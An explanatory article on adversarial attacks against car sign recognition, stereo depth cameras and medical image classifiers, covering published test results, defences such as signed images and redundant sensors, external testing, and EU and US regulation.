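In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The researchers made the printed signs without access to the car's model. For several years, each such test covered only one type of car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the traffic sign recognition systems of four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented recent models from popular brands and agreed with the manufacturers not to say which was which. They tried to hide STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the systems by covering parts of the signs with printed stickers.

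These were transfer attacks. The researchers rebuilt three published methods, RP₂, SIB and FTE, and ran each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in sunny weather, and repeated every test three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

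| Car and sign | Remembers signs it has seen | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks worked in all three runs, but only on one car and one type of sign. FTE, which had the highest published transfer rate (89.8%) and had already fooled a commercial car, failed on all four.

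Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool it at every moment when it could detect the sign, while an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

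Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects. It has ten chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the outcomes are independent. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In practice, successive camera frames look alike, so the true figures would be closer to 90% and 10%. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less when they accounted for this memory, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

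Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Car 1 resisted all six attacks without it and Car 2, the only car to fail, had it. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates probably matter at least as much.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four. The tests also covered only slow driving in good light and attacks prepared without queries, so they don't show what someone could do by adjusting a sticker after each drive past the car.

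### Stripes and distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the size of this shift gives the distance:

distance = focal length in pixels × space between the cameras / shift in pixels.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two pictures. The software measures this shift by matching details in one picture to the same details in the other. On a surface with stripes that repeat every six pixels, a shift of 36 or 24 pixels matches almost as well as the true 30. If the software picks 36, it places the object 8.3 metres away, and if it picks 24, 12.5 metres away.

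The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. An ordinary fence with regular stripes can cause the same error, so the weakness is a safety problem even without an attacker.

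The university's account gives no success rates, and other work suggests that a simple pattern is not always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a plain repeated pattern on a patch had almost no effect on an AI model, which estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres instead of 7. Its attack therefore optimises the gaps between the repeated parts. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a computed texture so that the vehicle blends into the background on the distance map. Textures made for one two-camera model also worked on others.

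Rampazzi's group also developed defences and tested them in simulations and on a real vehicle. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the software from selecting a wrong distance. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples.

These driving attacks change many pixels, and most need no queries to the target, so none is a pixel-level black-box attack in the sense used so far. They matter here because they show what an attacker can do without access to the image file.

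### An attacker with a copy

A safety-critical product should stay safe even if an attacker can test a copy as much as they like. Anyone can buy or rent a car to test, as in the traffic-sign study, and a hospital's diagnostic software may run on local computers. Query limits and detectors protect a company's server, but they don't help when the attacker has the device and disconnects it from the internet.

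An attacker can learn little about a car's classifier from normal use. The driver sees a sign on the display or doesn't, so each drive past a sign is one label-only query. At one drive per minute, 1,000 queries would take almost 17 hours. An attacker who removed the camera unit and fed it pictures directly could work much faster.

The path from sensor to model also needs protection. A scanner can attach a digital signature to each picture, calculated from every pixel with a secret key. The diagnostic software checks the signature just before classification and rejects the picture if even one colour value has changed. The system must resize or crop the picture after this check, or sign the result again. Otherwise, someone who controls an intermediate computer can still alter a pixel.

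A signature proves only that the image is the one the camera or scanner recorded. A photograph of a doctored road sign would still pass the check. A signature also offers little protection if the attacker controls the scanner, for example a clinic that sends scans to an insurer to justify a payment.

Someone who can alter a file could also replace the whole picture or the final report. A single changed pixel is harder to notice than a swapped scan because the patient's scan still looks right to anyone who opens it, but signing the file stops both.

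### Two models and two sensors

A second model can check the first, but its value depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose an attack fools each of two models on 20% of images. If their failures were independent, the attack would fool both on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of images. If half of the successful attacks on one model also work on the other, the attack fools both on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

| Result under attack | Independent failures | Half of the successes transfer |
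|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 4% | 10% |
| One wrong, one right | 32% | 20% |
| Both right | 64% | 70% |

A designer who assumed that the models fail independently would underestimate joint failures by a factor of 2.5. In the middle row, the models disagree, which shows that something is wrong but not which model is right. The system therefore needs a safe response to disagreement, and it has to tolerate false alarms, since two models sometimes disagree about ordinary pictures too.

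Even 10% may be too low, because it applies to an attack aimed at one model. Someone with copies of both models could search for a change that fools both at once. Sparse-RS, for instance, could keep a swap only if it lowered the larger of the two margins. The attack would succeed once both margins were below zero.

Models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data or built from the same pretrained network. Using different sensors helps more against an altered file, because changing pixels in a camera image doesn't affect the radar signal. The benefit is less certain against altered objects. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hid people from both ordinary and infrared cameras, and an attack that fooled systems combining a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and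 robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that nearby heat sources can also make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or detect ones that aren't there.

The engineers can best determine the transfer rate by attacking each model separately and trying every successful image on the other. They can then attack the combined system.

### Fallbacks and human control

Rampazzi warns that a sudden hard brake could endanger the vehicles behind, so a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree gives an attacker a simple way to cause a crash. Slowing down gradually and alerting the driver may be safer if the road ahead is probably clear. In a hospital, the obvious fallback is for a pathologist to read the slide without the software, but that takes time, and an attacker who triggered many false alarms could overwhelm the staff.

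A person can overrule the system only if they see the evidence in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second, so false braking may be well under way before the driver reacts. A driver who misses a sign on the display may still see it on the road.

Tissue analysis usually leaves enough time for human review, but the software may decide what the pathologist sees. If it shows only the tiles it marks as mitosis, the pathologist will never look at a dividing cell that one changed pixel has hidden. A small random check will probably miss such cells too. If an attacker has hidden ten cells in ten tiles and the pathologist checks a random 1% of the tiles marked normal, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Giving the pathologist the whole slide from the original scanner file is a much stronger safeguard.

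### Testing from outside

Manufacturers should test the model with full access and also attack the finished system through the inputs available to an outsider. Full-access testing is not enough on its own because gradient masking can hide errors that a black-box search finds. For a diagnostic classifier, attacks on the finished system should include one-pixel and few-pixel searches on the files the scanner produces. For a car, they should include printed signs, projected patterns and changes in light, at realistic speeds and distances.

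The tester also has to measure the system's final output. In a car that remembers signs it has detected, the share of camera frames in which a sign disappears is a poor predictor of whether the driver will see it on the display. In cancer screening, whether the slide's overall result changes matters more than the share of altered tiles. A software update can change either outcome, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the tests after each update.

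### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest law on this subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. Article 13 also requires them to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

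Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no number, and it tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform standards and measurement methods. A measurable rule would have to name the attack, the attacker's access, the pixel budget, the query budget and the highest acceptable success rate. For example, it could require that Sparse-RS, with 20 pixels and 10,000 queries, change the result on no more than 5% of a fixed set of scans. Without such details, two companies could both report 75% robustness after tests of very different difficulty.

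Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

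Diagnostic software usually belongs in the second row, because it counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessment before sale. Cooley notes that manufacturers can keep selling a type of system already on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. An older cancer detector could therefore remain on sale after August 2028 without meeting Article 15.

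The rules for medical devices may change again. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where the law for a particular product already gives equal protection. The Commission proposed a separate reform of medical-device law in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, the reform would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how the Act applies to each kind of product.

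The 2028 date covers products in section A of that list, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Motor vehicles are already in section B, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to add comparable requirements to vehicle law. The 2026 change moved machinery to section B too.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices lists model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should address. The draft sets no maximum success rate for an attack, and FDA guidance is not binding.

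Vehicle rules mostly regulate how manufacturers manage risk. UN Regulation 155, which applies in the EU and many other countries, requires manufacturers to have a system for identifying and handling cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering process for doing so. A manufacturer that follows both should consider altered signs and tampered camera data, but neither specifies how many attacks a sign reader must withstand. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, such as a camera that misjudges a striped fence. It leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standards, so a striped pattern that fools the camera falls under a different standard if someone put it there to cause harm.

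The US road safety agency is more specific in its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity advice, where it tells manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections by machine learning. This advice also sets no test that a car must pass.
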